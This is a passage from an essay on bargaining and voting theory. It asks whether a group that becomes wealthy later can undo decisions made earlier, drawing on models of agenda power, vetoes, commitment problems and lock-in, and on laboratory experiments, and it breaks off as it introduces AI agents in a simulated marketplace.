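In the last two rows, the patient party gets more than nine tenths whether it goes first or second. Wealth can make a group more patient, because reserves reduce how much it suffers while it waits. A late group that has become rich is therefore in a much better position than one that is still struggling.

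If AI lets both sides draft and answer offers faster, less value is lost between rounds, so d rises and going first matters less. Speeding up only one side can give that side nearly all the value, whoever proposes first. Suppose the two sides are equally patient, but each loses 1% of the value while waiting for the fast side's counteroffer and half while waiting for the slow side's. By the same reasoning as before, the fast side gets 99% if it proposes first and 98% if the slow side does, because the fast side loses almost nothing by refusing an offer, while the slow side loses half the value. If both were slow, the first proposer would get 67%.

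Rubinstein assumes that neither side gets anything until they agree. But a late group that wants to renegotiate an existing rule faces an opponent that already benefits from it and may lose nothing as talks drag on. In another version of the model, each side loses a fixed amount for every round of delay. If the first proposer loses less per round than the other side, it takes everything. If it loses more, it gets only the amount the other side loses in one round. This result is extreme, but it suggests why a late group may need some way to make keeping the existing rule worse for the early group before it can bargain on equal terms.

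### When it is better to go second

Esther Gal-Or showed in *First Mover and Second Mover Advantages* (1985) that whether it is better to move first or second depends on how each player responds to the other. In von Stackelberg's example, the follower wants to make less when the leader makes more, so the leader can reduce the follower's output by raising its own. When firms compete on price, the follower responds to a higher price from the leader by raising its own price by a smaller amount, and benefits from undercutting the leader.

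Van Damme and Hurkens (2004), in *Endogenous price leadership*, analyze such a game for two firms with similar but not identical products. In an example with zero costs, each firm sells 1 minus its own price plus half of its rival's price. If they set prices at the same time, both charge 0.667 and earn 0.444. If one goes first, it charges 0.714 and earns 0.446, while the other charges 0.679 and earns 0.460. Both earn more than when they move at the same time, but each would rather go second. When one firm is stronger because it has lower costs, van Damme and Hurkens conclude that it is likely to go first, even though it would rather go second, because waiting is riskier for it.

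Von Stengel (2010), in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, proves that under fairly general conditions the follower in a symmetric game either earns more than the leader or does worse than if both had moved at the same time. A group that moves late in such a game therefore either benefits or loses by it.

Going first can also give away information. Gal-Or (1987), in *First Mover Disadvantages with Private Information*, returns to competition over quantities but gives the leader private information about demand. The follower can infer demand from the leader's output, so the leader produces less to suggest that demand is low. The follower usually isn't fooled, and in a wide range of cases it does better than the leader.

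Osborne describes an election in which two candidates choose their positions in turn and care only about winning. If no position would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, the second candidate wins by seeing the first candidate's position and picking one that beats it. The last proposer in some legislatures has similar power. In both cases, the late mover needs to know what the early one did and still be free to respond.

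### A contest that can destroy the prize

The cryptographer Wei Dai devised a game in which the first player's best move is to give up. At most one of two players, A and B, can win, and both can lose. A prefers to win but thinks a victory for B is much better than no victory. B cares only about winning.

| | A wins | B wins | Both lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Value to B | 0 | 3 | 0 |

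Player A moves first and has a button. Pressing it ends the game, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both players lose. A can also surrender, which makes player B the winner, or pass the button to B. B then has the same three options, with a 60% chance of winning if it presses. If B also passes, each player has a 50% chance of winning.

Backward induction starts with B's turn. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing, so B presses. A knows B will press, so passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, while pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2. A therefore surrenders, and B wins without taking any risk.

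A loses the contest because it cares about avoiding disaster and B doesn't. The players have the same button and the same odds, and A would do worse if B went first, because B would press at once and leave A with 1.2 instead of 2. If A cared only about its own victory, it would press on the first turn and expect 1.8, while B would get nothing. If both players valued the other's victory at 2, both would pass and each would expect 2.5. A could copy B's willingness to press, but by its own standards it would be worse off than if it surrendered.

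The symmetry argument for later wealth assumes a contest over a fixed total, which for this purpose is equivalent to a zero-sum contest. Whatever one side loses, the other gains, so neither can threaten a move that is bad for both. In Wei Dai's game the total varies, with the two players' values adding up to 3, 5 or 0 depending on the outcome. The players also have different values, which breaks the symmetry. But symmetry alone wouldn't be enough, since von Stackelberg's two firms are identical and the follower still can't profitably copy the leader.

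A defender of the symmetry argument can reply that the long-run contest would be close to zero-sum if people had solved alignment, because groups that care mainly about their resources in the distant future would be dividing a nearly fixed stock. The main problem with this reply is that competing for the stock can use it up. Suppose two groups each own half of one territory and compete for a second territory of equal value. Each spends some of what it has, and they divide the second territory in proportion to their spending. In equilibrium, each spends half of its original holding and wins half of the new territory. If each territory is worth 1, each group ends up with 0.75, whereas a peaceful split would have given it 1. Equal starting resources still lead to equal shares in this example, but the total is smaller. The shares may also be unequal if one side is more willing than the other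 to risk destroying the prize.

### Delay as a weapon

So far, each contest has concerned a single decision. A group that has to influence several at once can have as many resources as its rival and still have too few where they matter. *Delay as Agenda Setting* (Anton and Yao, 2021) models two players who face two unrelated proposals over two periods. Each player has a limited amount of influence per period, such as staff time or attention, and can't save it for later. One proposal comes up in the first period and either passes or is delayed. The other comes up in the second period, when the players settle it along with the first proposal if that was delayed.

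In the main example, A and B both want proposal Y, but A cares about it far more. B badly wants proposal X, which A mildly opposes. Each proposal has a 20% chance of passing without either player's influence. A player who concentrates on one proposal can raise or lower its chance by 10 percentage points, and a player who faces both must divide its influence between them.

Suppose Y comes first. B likes Y but uses all of its influence against it, to keep it from passing at once. If Y does pass at once, A can oppose X with full force in the second period, and X has a 20% chance of passing. If Y is still open, A will spend nearly everything on Y, and X has a 29% chance. Anton and Yao call this tactic pinning. In the example, pinning gives B a small gain at a large loss to A. It raises the overall chance that X passes from 25.5% to 27.4% and cuts the chance that Y passes from 58% to 45%.

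If X comes first, A does the reverse and supports a proposal it dislikes. Once X is settled, B's best option is to help with Y. Anton and Yao call this focusing, and both players gain from it, B by about 30%. Neither has to trust the other to return a favour later, so focusing avoids the commitment problem that spoils many vote trades. Unlike pinning, which requires the players to disagree about the second proposal, focusing requires them to agree about it.

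Anton and Yao apply the model to Richard Nixon's proposal for national health insurance in early 1974, when Congress was considering his impeachment over Watergate. Health insurance was a Democratic cause, and passing it would have taken time and attention that the Democrats needed for impeachment. Some observers have read the offer as an attempt to distract the Democrats. Senator Edward Kennedy, the leading Democratic advocate of national health insurance, did not support the plan, and it failed. The Democrats avoided being pinned but gave up a bill that many of them had wanted for years, and Kennedy reportedly came to consider that failure his biggest regret.

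A late group that wants to reopen ten early decisions is easy to pin. The early group can keep the less important ones unresolved through appeals, requests for further study and partial concessions, while it concentrates on the one it most needs to protect. The late group can use the same tactic if the early group also has many positions to defend. Money helps to the extent that it can pay for more people to work on more questions at once, but it can't easily give a minister or a judge more time. A dispute can also last so long that what the parties are fighting over loses its value. The chipmakers Intel and AMD spent years in court over AMD's right to use Intel's designs, and Anton and Yao suggest that the uncertainty tied AMD to more expensive research and made it harder to win customers. By the time the companies settled, the rights no longer mattered much to the competition between them.

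## Models of reversal: what it costs to undo a decision

Once a late group has as much money as the early one, it can try to reverse an old decision by winning over enough voters to repeal it or by paying the early group to give it up. Repeal depends on how many people have to agree, and paying the early group depends on whether the two groups can strike a deal that will last.

### Whose agreement a change needs

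Suppose the thirty-member grid council sets a yearly connection fee, and any change needs twenty votes. If the members line up by the fee they want, from lowest to highest, the pivotal voters are the eleventh, who wants 80, and the twentieth, who wants 120. A cut needs the twentieth member's vote because only nineteen members come before them, and an increase needs the eleventh's because only nineteen come after.

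If the fee is 110, the twentieth member rejects any cut and the eleventh rejects any increase, so the fee stays at 110 even if seventeen of the thirty members want a lower one. The same two members block any change to a fee between 80 and 120. As in the spending model, a late group that can make a proposal can cut a fee of 160 to 80 in one vote, because the twentieth member's preferred fee is as far from 80 as from 160. The group could cut a fee of 130 only to 110, and could not cut a fee of 120 at all. An early group that wants a high fee to last should therefore set it at 120.

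In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), Keith Krehbiel argued that the decisive vote in Congress is often the one that ends a Senate filibuster, which usually takes sixty of the hundred senators, or the one that overrides a presidential veto, which takes two thirds of each chamber. He concluded that gridlock, in which a majority wants a change and doesn't get it, is normal even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency.

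LegBranch's *The Senate is gridlocked but not for the reason you might think* attributes gridlock more to senators' unwillingness to make the effort it takes to win than to Senate rules. If that is right, some deadlocks that seem to come from the rules persist partly because breaking them takes effort, and a group that became rich later could pay for the research and campaigning that would break them.

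*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (George Tsebelis, 2000) applies similar reasoning to any political system. A veto player is a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. Change gets harder as the number of veto players grows and as their aims move apart. Adding a veto player whose wishes lie between those of the existing ones makes no difference, which Tsebelis calls absorption. In the fee example, if the existing veto players want 80 and 120, adding one who wants 100 does not change the stuck range.

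A late group might demand its own veto once it becomes powerful. If it wants a fee of 60, its veto widens the stuck range to 60–120. The veto would prevent a later increase in a fee of 70, but it would not help the group lower a fee of 110.

The late group can more easily undo old decisions if it removes veto players. Tsebelis describes how President Mitterrand refused to sign government ordinances that the right-wing majority in the French parliament wanted. The majority then introduced the same measures as ordinary laws, which he couldn't veto. When a system can't produce change, judges or officials may start making policy themselves, or people may replace the government or even the regime. A late group that can't win in the council may therefore have a better chance outside it.

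Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed in *Resistance to Reform* (1991) that uncertainty can protect a decision even under simple majority rule. Suppose a repeal would give 60 of 100 voters a gain of 1 and the other 40 a loss of 1. Forty of the winners know who they are. The remaining 60 voters know only that 20 of them will gain and 40 will lose, so each expects to lose a third of a unit on average and votes no. If somebody imposed the repeal for a trial year, all 60 winners would learn that they gain from it and would vote to keep it. The late group could instead pay each of the 60 uncertain voters slightly more than a third of a unit in advance and win the vote for just over 20 in total.

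### Why the early group might refuse to sell

Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that when people can trade rights freely and cheaply, the rights end up with whoever values them most, no matter who held them first. In the political version of this argument, groups agree on the policy that benefits them most in total, and those who gain pay those who lose. If this were true, any early decision would be reversed once it harmed the late group more than it benefited the early one.

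In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), Daron Acemoglu argues that politics often doesn't work like this, mainly because of the commitment problem. Suppose a decision is worth 10 a year to the early group and costs the late group 14 a year, forever. At 5% interest, those amounts are worth 200 and 280 now, so any price in between would suit both groups. But each group has only 100 in money, so the late group can't pay 200 at once. It could offer 12 a year, which would leave both groups 2 a year better off, but once the early group has given up its power over the decision, the late group has no reason to keep paying. The early group expects this and refuses, so the late group can't buy the reversal, even though it has as much money as the early group and reversal would create 4 a year in total.

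A bank that lent the late group the missing 100 would face the same risk unless it could seize something when the payments stopped. If the 14 a year is income from a power station, the bank can take the station as security and the deal may go through, but the bank would have nothing to seize if the 14 is the value of a say in future decisions.

The groups might get around the problem by renting. The early group suspends its decision for a year at a time, and the late group pays 12 in advance for each year. This fails if nobody can undo the suspension, or if the late group has to invest before it benefits. Suppose the late group gains the 14 a year only after spending 60 on equipment that has no other use. At 5% interest, the equipment costs it 3 a year, so it can afford a rent of up to 11, and the early group would accept anything above 10. But once the late group has bought the equipment,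 the early group can raise the rent to almost 14. The late group can foresee that it would then lose nearly 3 a year, so it never buys the equipment, which economists call the hold-up problem.

The early group's own promises are just as weak. In its background paper for the 2024 economics prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) explains that a ruling elite can't credibly promise to govern well while it keeps the power to change its mind. *The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory experiment, found that players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even if using them meant redistributing political power.

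### Demanding control instead of promises

The Academy's paper includes a small model based on the work of Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, who shared the prize. In it, a country has 20 rulers and 80 other people. Everyone owns an asset that earns 10 in the open economy or 6 in the informal one. The rulers can take everything the others earn openly but only half of what they earn informally. The 80 therefore work informally and keep 3 each, while each ruler gets 22, with 10 from their own asset and 12 in taxes. Total income is 680, but it would be 1,000 if everyone worked in the open economy.

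The 80 can revolt and are sure to win, but a revolt destroys part of every asset. If half of each asset would survive, everyone would end up with 5, so the 80 would rather revolt than keep the 3 they have now. The rulers could promise to cut taxes, but they would raise them again as soon as the others had moved into the open economy. They therefore hand over power, and everybody earns 10. If less than 30% of each asset would survive, a revolt isn't worth it, and the rulers keep their power and their wasteful taxes.

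If both sides could make binding promises, the rulers would never give up power. If half of each asset would survive a revolt and the two sides split the gains from avoiding one equally, each ruler would get 17.5 and each of the 80 others about 8.1. The 80 are better off when promises aren't binding, because the rulers then have to give them control.

A late group in a strong bargaining position is safer asking for the right to make proposals than for money or a favourable ruling. The early group may later take back the money or the ruling, and the late group can use the right to make proposals to protect whatever else it wins.

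This matters most if its strength is temporary. In the laureates' fuller models, chances to revolt come and go. In a version Osborne summarizes, if these chances are rare, there is an equilibrium where the rich permanently hand over control as soon as one occurs.

Suppose a late group could win 5 a year forever by fighting. In years when it can fight, the early group can pay it 8 not to, but in other years the early group pays nothing. At 5% interest, fighting now is worth 105. Accepting the payments is worth 8 now plus 160 times the share of future years in which the late group can fight, which comes to more than 105 only if that share is above about six years in ten. A late group whose wealth keeps it strong can therefore rely on payments more than one with a brief advantage, because the early group knows it will have to keep making them.

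Control may not last either. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes models in which a new democracy can't credibly promise the old elite low taxes, so the elite takes power back in a coup.

If the balance of strength changes fast enough, the two sides may not reach a deal. Robert Powell traced many bargaining breakdowns to large, rapid shifts in strength, which can cause conflict even when neither side is hiding anything. Suppose an early and a late group are dividing an income of 10 a year, worth 210 today at 5% interest. Either can start a fight that settles the matter for good but destroys a fifth of the income. The early group has an 80% chance of winning this year and a 50% chance from next year on.

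Fighting now is worth 134 to the early group. If it waits, the late group can insist on 40% of the income, which is what an even fight would be worth to the late group. The early group would then get all the income this year and at most 60% afterwards, which is worth 130, so it fights. If the late group's chance of winning instead rose by three percentage points a year, the early group could keep all the income for ten years and 60% after that. Waiting would then be worth 158, so the early group would have no reason to fight.

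The early group may also try to use its agenda power to keep the late group from reaching parity. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites sometimes block a new technology that would make their country richer because they might lose power. They use this to explain why Russia and Austria-Hungary industrialized late.

### Costs that rise as others adapt

A decision can also become more expensive to reverse because people build on it. W. Brian Arthur modelled this in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Adopters arrive in random order and choose between two technologies. Some prefer one and some the other, but all value a technology more if many people already use it, which economists call increasing returns. A run of early adopters with the same taste can put one technology so far ahead that everyone after them chooses it. The winner may be the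 worse technology, and the subsidy needed to change the outcome keeps growing.

Paul Pierson argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that this process is especially common in politics. A law binds everybody, so people who dislike it can't adopt a different one by themselves. People in power can use it to get more. Voters have trouble telling which policies caused which results, and competition does less to correct mistakes than it does in markets.

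In a simple model, 100 firms use technical standard A, and each earns 1 for every other firm on its standard, or 99. If all of them used standard B, each would earn 1.5 for every other firm, or 148.5, but a firm that switches alone earns nothing. If a late group buys 50 of the firms and moves them all to B, each of those firms earns 73.5, less than it earned on A. If the group had arrived when only ten firms used A, it could have started 22 new firms on B and earned 31.5 from each, compared with 31 if they had joined A.

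Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) that when a better option is available, somebody can usually profit by organizing the move to it. The example supports them. Once the late group has moved, each remaining firm has only 49 partners on standard A and would earn 75 by switching alone. The rest therefore switch, and every firm ends up with 148.5. The late group needs only enough money to last until then. Forty firms moving together would have been enough to make the others follow.

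The move fails if one early group owns the other 50 firms and has a reason to keep standard A that is worth 100 to each of them. The early group then keeps A, which leaves the late group with 73.5. But A is then worth slightly more than B to the 100 firms as a whole, so Liebowitz and Margolis wouldn't call its survival a mistake. Their objection is strongest for standards that a group can abandon on its own, and weaker for a law that binds everyone until twenty council members vote to change it.

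### Where wealth makes up for the rules

Acemoglu and Robinson also give reasons to think that resources can overcome formal disadvantages. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008) separates the power a group has under formal rules from the power it gets through money, organization or force. In their model, two groups compete in every period, and the formal rules favor one of them. The winner chooses the economic institutions for that period and the political institutions for the next. A group that loses formal power has a reason to invest more in other sources of power, which can offset some of the loss.

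In a simpler model, two groups compete for a decision worth 90 to each. Each group's chance of winning is its share of total spending, but the rules count the early group's spending double. In equilibrium, both groups spend 20 and the late group wins one time in three. If the decision is worth 180 to the late group, it spends 45, twice the early group's 22.5, which offsets the early group's advantage and lets the late group win half the time.

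Repeated contests also help the late group. If it has a one-in-three chance of winning each contest, it has an 87% chance of winning at least one of the first five, and a single win may let it change the rules. The group loses these later chances if the decision becomes final after the first contest.

Wealth can also protect a group that held power early but has lost its formal position. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences recounts Acemoglu and Robinson's example of the American South after the Civil War. Former slaves gained the vote, but the plantation system survived for decades. Landowners and their allies kept labour cheap by limiting competition for workers and restricting their movement. They also used disenfranchisement, intimidation and violence. Acemoglu and Robinson use the term "captured democracy" for a democracy whose economic institutions still favour a small elite.

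The order in which groups spend their money matters too. Tim Groseclose and James Snyder's *Buying Supermajorities* (1996) models two rivals who buy votes one after the other. Suppose the thirty council members care only about payments, each group has 100 to spend, and repeal takes twenty votes. If the early group pays first, it can offer every member about 3.3, and the late group can then outbid it for twenty members for about 67. To prevent repeal, the early group would need 150, or 5 for each member, so that buying any twenty would cost the late group 100. If repeal took only sixteen votes, the early group would need about 188. With equal budgets, the group that pays last therefore wins under either rule.

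An early group that still controls the proposals may not need to pay for votes. *A Carrot and Stick Approach to Agenda-Setting* (Dahm and Glazer, 2015) models a setter who faces three legislators over two rounds. In each round, the setter can propose to tax every legislator a third of a dollar and spend the proceeds. A proposal needs two votes to pass, so in the second round the setter returns a third of a dollar to each of two legislators and keeps the rest. The legislator left out loses a third of a dollar.

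In the first round, the setter proposes to keep the whole dollar, and the legislators know it will leave out anyone who votes no. If the other two vote yes, a legislator who votes no still pays the first tax and is certain to lose another third in the second round. A legislator who votes yes has only a one in three chance of being left out. All three therefore vote for a proposal that harms them. The threat is credible because the setter has to leave somebody out anyway. A late group that wants these votes has to offer more than the legislators fear losing. Dahm and Glazer find that entitlements, which guarantee benefits by law, weaken the setter because they leave it less to withhold.

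Money may also buy a place on the agenda. *Auctioning off the Agenda* (Čopič and Katz, 2012) treats a legislature's scarce debating time as slots for sale. Groups make proposals, a scheduler chooses which go forward, and the legislature accepts or rejects the whole package. Suppose two groups want the only slot for a plan to divide 100, and winning a majority costs 30. They outbid each other until the scheduler gets nearly all of the remaining 70. The late group can compete for the slot on equal terms, but whichever group wins keeps little of the 100.

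When side payments are illegal, groups must compete through the content of their proposals, which pulls policy toward the scheduler's own view. In one of Čopič and Katz's examples, a defence committee and a health committee both want change, but the scheduler prefers the default, so the default stays in place. A moderate scheduler can also restrain committees with extreme views. Their model requires the scheduler to fill every slot, so it leaves out one of the simplest uses of agenda power, scheduling nothing. In a related model by Gilat Levy and Ronny Razin, a group that pays more has a better chance of getting onto the agenda, but the session may end before any proposal takes effect.

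### Higher thresholds for choices that nobody can undo

There is a good argument for making some changes hard. In *Brexit*, Moldovanu and Rosar (2021) model an electorate that can vote repeatedly on whether to leave a union but cannot rejoin once it has left. In each period, staying is worth 0.5 to everyone. Leaving is worth 1 to the people it currently benefits and nothing to the rest, and the share who benefit changes between periods.

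Suppose leaving benefits 40% of people on average, and people value each period at 95% of the one before. If they leave, the average person loses 0.1 in each later period, for a discounted total of 1.9. Even if leaving benefited everybody today, the immediate gain would be only 0.5, so the best policy is never to leave. More generally, if the average share who benefit, p, is below one half, never leaving is best when people value each period at least 1/(2(1 − p)) as much as the one before, which is about 83% when p is 40%.

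A simple majority may vote to leave anyway. Suppose leaving would immediately benefit 70% of voters in four periods out of ten and 20% in the other six. If people expect everyone to vote for whatever benefits them today, they also expect to leave soon whatever happens now. Staying is then worth only 0.40 to them in later periods, less than the 0.5 that those who benefit today gain by leaving. Those who benefit today therefore vote to leave, and the expectation comes true. If people instead expect nobody to vote for leaving, staying is worth 1.9 and everyone votes to stay. A 75% threshold removes the bad outcome because 70% can no longer carry the vote, so nobody has reason to expect an exit soon.

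Moldovanu and Rosar find that setting the threshold too low can do much more damage than setting it too high. They also study a rule that makes staying permanent if it wins by enough and calls a new vote if the result is close. Nigel Farage, who campaigned to leave the European Union, said before the 2016 referendum that a 52 to 48 vote to stay would be "unfinished business". If either side needs 60% for a final victory in the example, people who vote for what benefits them today would make staying permanent in six periods out of ten. This raises the later value of staying from 0.40 to 1.25, so even people who would gain from leaving today vote to stay.

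The model supports a high threshold for irreversible choices, but not for changing a rule that could later be changed back. The grid council requires twenty votes for both. If it required twenty to grant a twenty-year connection but only sixteen to revise the rules for future applicants, the late group would be one vote short of revising them instead of five.

The table sets out when equal resources are likely to be enough in these models.

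| What matters | Equal resources may be enough | Equal resources are often too little |
|---|---|---|
| Voting rule | The old decision lies outside the range that pivotal voters protect, and the late group can make a proposal | The decision lies inside that range, or nobody will propose a change |
| Payment | The late group can pay at once, offer security for a loan or rent the reversal year by year | It can only promise to pay after the early group has given up control |
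| Strength over time | The late group stays strong, or uses a brief advantage to gain control of proposals | It accepts promises in exchange for a brief advantage |
| Speed of the shift | Strength shifts slowly enough for both sides to prefer a deal | The early group does better to fight now or block the change |
| Increasing returns | The late group can switch first and survive until others follow | A law binds everyone, or the early group has its own reasons to stay |
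| Buying votes | The late group pays last | The early group can reward and punish voters in later decisions |
| Access to the agenda | The scheduler sells slots to the highest bidder | The scheduler prefers the default or can leave slots empty |
| Irreversible choices | A high threshold has kept the choice open until the late group can take part | A bare majority has already made the choice |

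## Controlled experiments with people and with AI agents

In the models, everyone calculates well and cares only about their own payoff. Researchers can test this assumption by giving participants the same money and vote, and changing only who makes proposals or the order of the questions.

### Steering a vote with the order of questions

In the 1970s, Charles Plott and Michael Levine belonged to a flying club that had to choose a new fleet of planes. There were many possible fleets, and the club asked them to devise an orderly way to vote. They had a rough idea from earlier meetings of what other members wanted, and they arranged the questions so that the fleet they preferred would win. Palfrey (2014), in *Experiments in Political Economy*, recounts that the club chose that fleet, although another would have beaten it in a head-to-head vote.

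A single vote with no comparison doesn't prove much, but Plott and Levine also ran a laboratory version, reported in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978). A committee of 21 people voted on five options, and each member's pay depended on which one won. Option A would have beaten each of the others head to head, and option E would have lost to each of them. The committee voted between groups of options, such as A and B against C, D and E, until only one option was left.

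Plott and Levine assumed that some voters judge a group of options by its best option, some by its worst and some by the average. An organizer can then defeat a popular option by grouping it with an unpopular one. Suppose a voter would earn 10 from A, 8 from B, 7 from C, 6 from D and nothing from E, and must first choose between a group containing A and E and a group containing B, C and D. A voter who looks at the worst option compares 0 with 6, and one who looks at the average compares 5 with 7, so both choose the second group and lose A, their favourite. A voter who looked ahead would choose the first group, because A would easily beat E in the next vote.

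Plott and Levine used pilot sessions to estimate how common each habit was, then designed agendas that would mostly lead to a different result from the one far-sighted voters would reach. Their predictions generally held, except in one session where the committee could take a straw vote on the later questions and chose A. In the other sessions, members knew only their own payments and could describe them to each other only in general terms, which made later votes hard to predict. Plott and Levine claimed only that control through the agenda is possible "within a range of circumstances" whose limits they didn't know.

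Better information doesn't always help people look ahead when they vote. In a 1988 experiment that Palfrey describes, Herzberg and Wilson put each participant on a committee with four computer voters and provided enough information to work out how the computers would vote at every stage. Participants still reached the outcome expected from voting for their immediate preference more often than the one expected from looking ahead. However, they had only one paid trial, and they were told in the instructions that the computers voted for their immediate preferences, which may have encouraged them to do the same.

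A late group could pay for polls that serve the same purpose as a straw vote. Polls would help most when one option beats all the others, as A did. When majority preferences form a cycle, voters can still lose to an agenda setter even if they foresee every step.

### What proposers get from real committees

Eavey and Miller (1983), in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, tested whether a setter, the only person allowed to make proposals, can impose the proposal they like best among those a majority would accept. When anyone could make proposals, committees usually chose the median voter's favourite, as the theory predicts. When only the setter could, the result moved toward the setter's wishes, but setters offered the other members considerably more than the minimum they should in theory have accepted. Eavey and Miller concluded that a monopoly on proposals lets someone bargain with a committee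 but not dictate to it.

It made no difference whether the setter had one take-it-or-leave-it offer or could make another after a rejection. This counts against models in which a final offer gives the setter a large advantage. Palfrey suspects that the procedure obscured the difference, because Eavey and Miller let people argue and bargain at length. Voters had time to form blocs, and a persuasive setter could do better than a clumsy one. Participants also had no chance to learn from experience. When Palfrey wrote, he knew of nobody who had repeated the experiment with modern methods.

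Setters may fall short because people dislike unfair results. Eavey and Miller ran a separate experiment in which the fair option differed from the one that no majority would vote to replace, and three-person committees chose the fair one eight times out of ten. Salant and Goodstein (1990) proposed instead that voters ignore gains below a certain size. They estimated that size from their own experiment and found that it also accounted for Eavey and Miller's results. Under either explanation, a late group that wants to overturn a decision should plan to offer more than a token improvement to the voters it needs.

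The right to block proposals is also valuable on its own. Kormendi and Plott (1982) let one member of a five-person committee, the gatekeeper, keep other members' proposals from coming to a vote. Committees with the same preferences but no gatekeeper tended to settle near one policy, while those with a gatekeeper settled along the line between that policy and the gatekeeper's favourite. When the researchers gave the role to a different member, the results shifted toward that member's favourite.

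Adding a rival proposer may not be enough to restore the balance. In *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control*, Eavey (1987) had more than one agency make proposals to three-person committees and found that simply duplicating an agency's functions was not enough. This suggests that a second seat on the grid committee would be worth less to a late group than it seems if the two proposers had no reason to compete.

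### The proposer's share when anyone might propose next

Most later experiments use a model that David Baron and John Ferejohn published in 1989. A committee of n members divides a dollar. A randomly chosen member proposes a split, which needs q votes to pass. If it fails, a new proposer is drawn at random, and the dollar is worth only d times as much as before. Each member can therefore expect an average of d/n if the first proposal fails. The first proposer offers that amount to q − 1 other members, gives the rest nothing and keeps 1 − (q − 1)d/n.

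If a committee has five members, needs three votes and loses nothing from delay, the proposer keeps 60 cents and pays two others 20 cents each. In a committee of thirty that needs twenty votes, the proposer would keep 37 cents, about eleven times an equal share. Everyone has the same chance of proposing, so the advantage goes to whoever is drawn first.

Baranski and Morton (2021), in *The determinants of multilateral bargaining*, reanalyzed the data from every majority-rule experiment on this model through 2018. Most agreements came without delay, proposers asked for more than they offered others, and the most common winning coalition was the smallest one that could pass a proposal. But when a proposal failed, members retaliated against its proposer and supporters. Baranski and Morton suggest that fear of retaliation may keep proposers from asking for too much.

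Marina Agranov's survey, *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020), describes how far proposers' shares fall short of the model's prediction. In five-member committees that Fréchette, Kagel and Lehrer studied in 2003, proposers got more than anyone else but much less than predicted, even after many rounds of practice. When another member could amend the proposal before the vote, the proposer's share was even smaller and agreement took longer.

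Talking can make the outcome less equal. Agranov and Tergiman let members of five-person committees exchange private messages before a proposal. Those who weren't proposing competed for a place in the coalition by naming the lowest amount they would accept. The proposer chose those who asked for the least and kept significantly more than without messages. Under a unanimity rule, members talked mostly in public and about fairness, and the shares became more equal.

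Other experiments in the survey compare the right to propose with other sources of power. Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli varied how many votes each member controlled separately from how likely that member was to propose. Gamson's Law predicts that coalition partners get shares in proportion to the votes they bring, but Baron and Ferejohn's model fitted the results better, though not perfectly. Extra votes were therefore worth less than a simple count suggests, so a late group that wins over members without gaining the right to propose would probably gain less than its added votes imply. Kagel, Sung and Winter separated the power to veto from the power to propose in three-person committees and found that the veto was stronger.

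### Decisions that stay open

In these experiments, a committee makes one decision and then dissolves. In *The dynamics of distributive politics* (2012), Marco Battaglini and Thomas Palfrey instead had three-person committees divide a new sum every round. They picked a proposer at random each round, and the division the committee adopted became the default for the next one. No decision was final, so a member who did badly early on could hope to reverse the result as soon as they got to propose.

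Theory predicts that each proposer will eventually take everything, since a member who already has nothing loses nothing by agreeing. Results came closest to this when the researchers limited the possible divisions so that majorities would prefer the alternatives to an equal split. When proposers could choose any division, they often shared equally. Battaglini and Palfrey found that the gap between theory and behaviour shrinks if each extra dollar is worth less to people than the last, since they then prefer a steady third to an occasional windfall.

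The working-paper version of *The dynamics of distributive politics* describes voting as "selfish and myopic", meaning that people voted for whatever paid them more immediately. A proposer should therefore have been able to overturn an equal split by offering half to one partner and nothing to the third person. Equal splits survived anyway, which suggests that what people chose to propose mattered more than what they were willing to vote for. Baron, Bowen and Nunnari later let players send messages in this game. Private messages raised the share of two-person deals from less than a third to nearly half, and public messages almost eliminated such deals.

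An early advantage lasted much longer when the proposer could keep the post. Agranov, Cotton and Tergiman (2020) compared committees that drew a new proposer every round with committees in which the proposer stayed on for as long as a majority agreed. The two rules should produce the same results if players ignore what others did in earlier rounds, which is a standard assumption in game theory. Instead, *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* reports that proposers who could stay did so for long stretches by repeatedly rewarding the same partners, and that they ended up much richer than the other members. When the post changed hands at random, most committees divided the money equally among all their members. A majority could have removed a proposer at any time, but enough members benefited from the arrangement to keep it going.

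Vetoes had a similar effect. In Nunnari's (2019) game, each decision became the default for the next round, so a player with a veto could refuse any loss and accept any gain. That player's share rose gradually, and divisions that gave them most of the money tended to last.

Small costs can also keep a bad default in place. In another experiment that Palfrey discusses, Herzberg and Wilson (1991) charged every member of a committee a fee each time a proposal passed. Some committees never moved away from a starting point that was bad for all of them. Members seem to have voted against changes that would have benefited them immediately because they expected more changes, and more fees, to follow.

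None of these designs matches the theory of Ali and colleagues, where one setter makes every proposal, adapts each to the previous vote and knows which round is last. Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* comes fairly close. Its chair chooses the order in which a committee votes on a known series of proposals, but cannot invent new ones and so has less power than the setter in the theory. Chairs arranged the order in their own favour, and members traded votes in ways that favoured early proposals. Members did little to punish the chair, partly because chairs returned favours more often than other members did.

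A direct test could use the game in which Ali and colleagues predict that a setter takes all of three voters' money in three rounds. Experiments on single decisions suggest that the setter would get less, because the voters could retaliate between rounds.

### AI agents and the first offer

AI agents now make some of the same kinds of choices for people. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market where AI agents represent both buyers and sellers. In the smaller version, 33 customers want a meal or building work, which 99 businesses offer. Each customer's agent searches a list, asks businesses questions, receives offers and pays for one. A purchase has value only if it includes everything the customer asked for, and the agent's instructions are to find the cheapest business that offers all of it.

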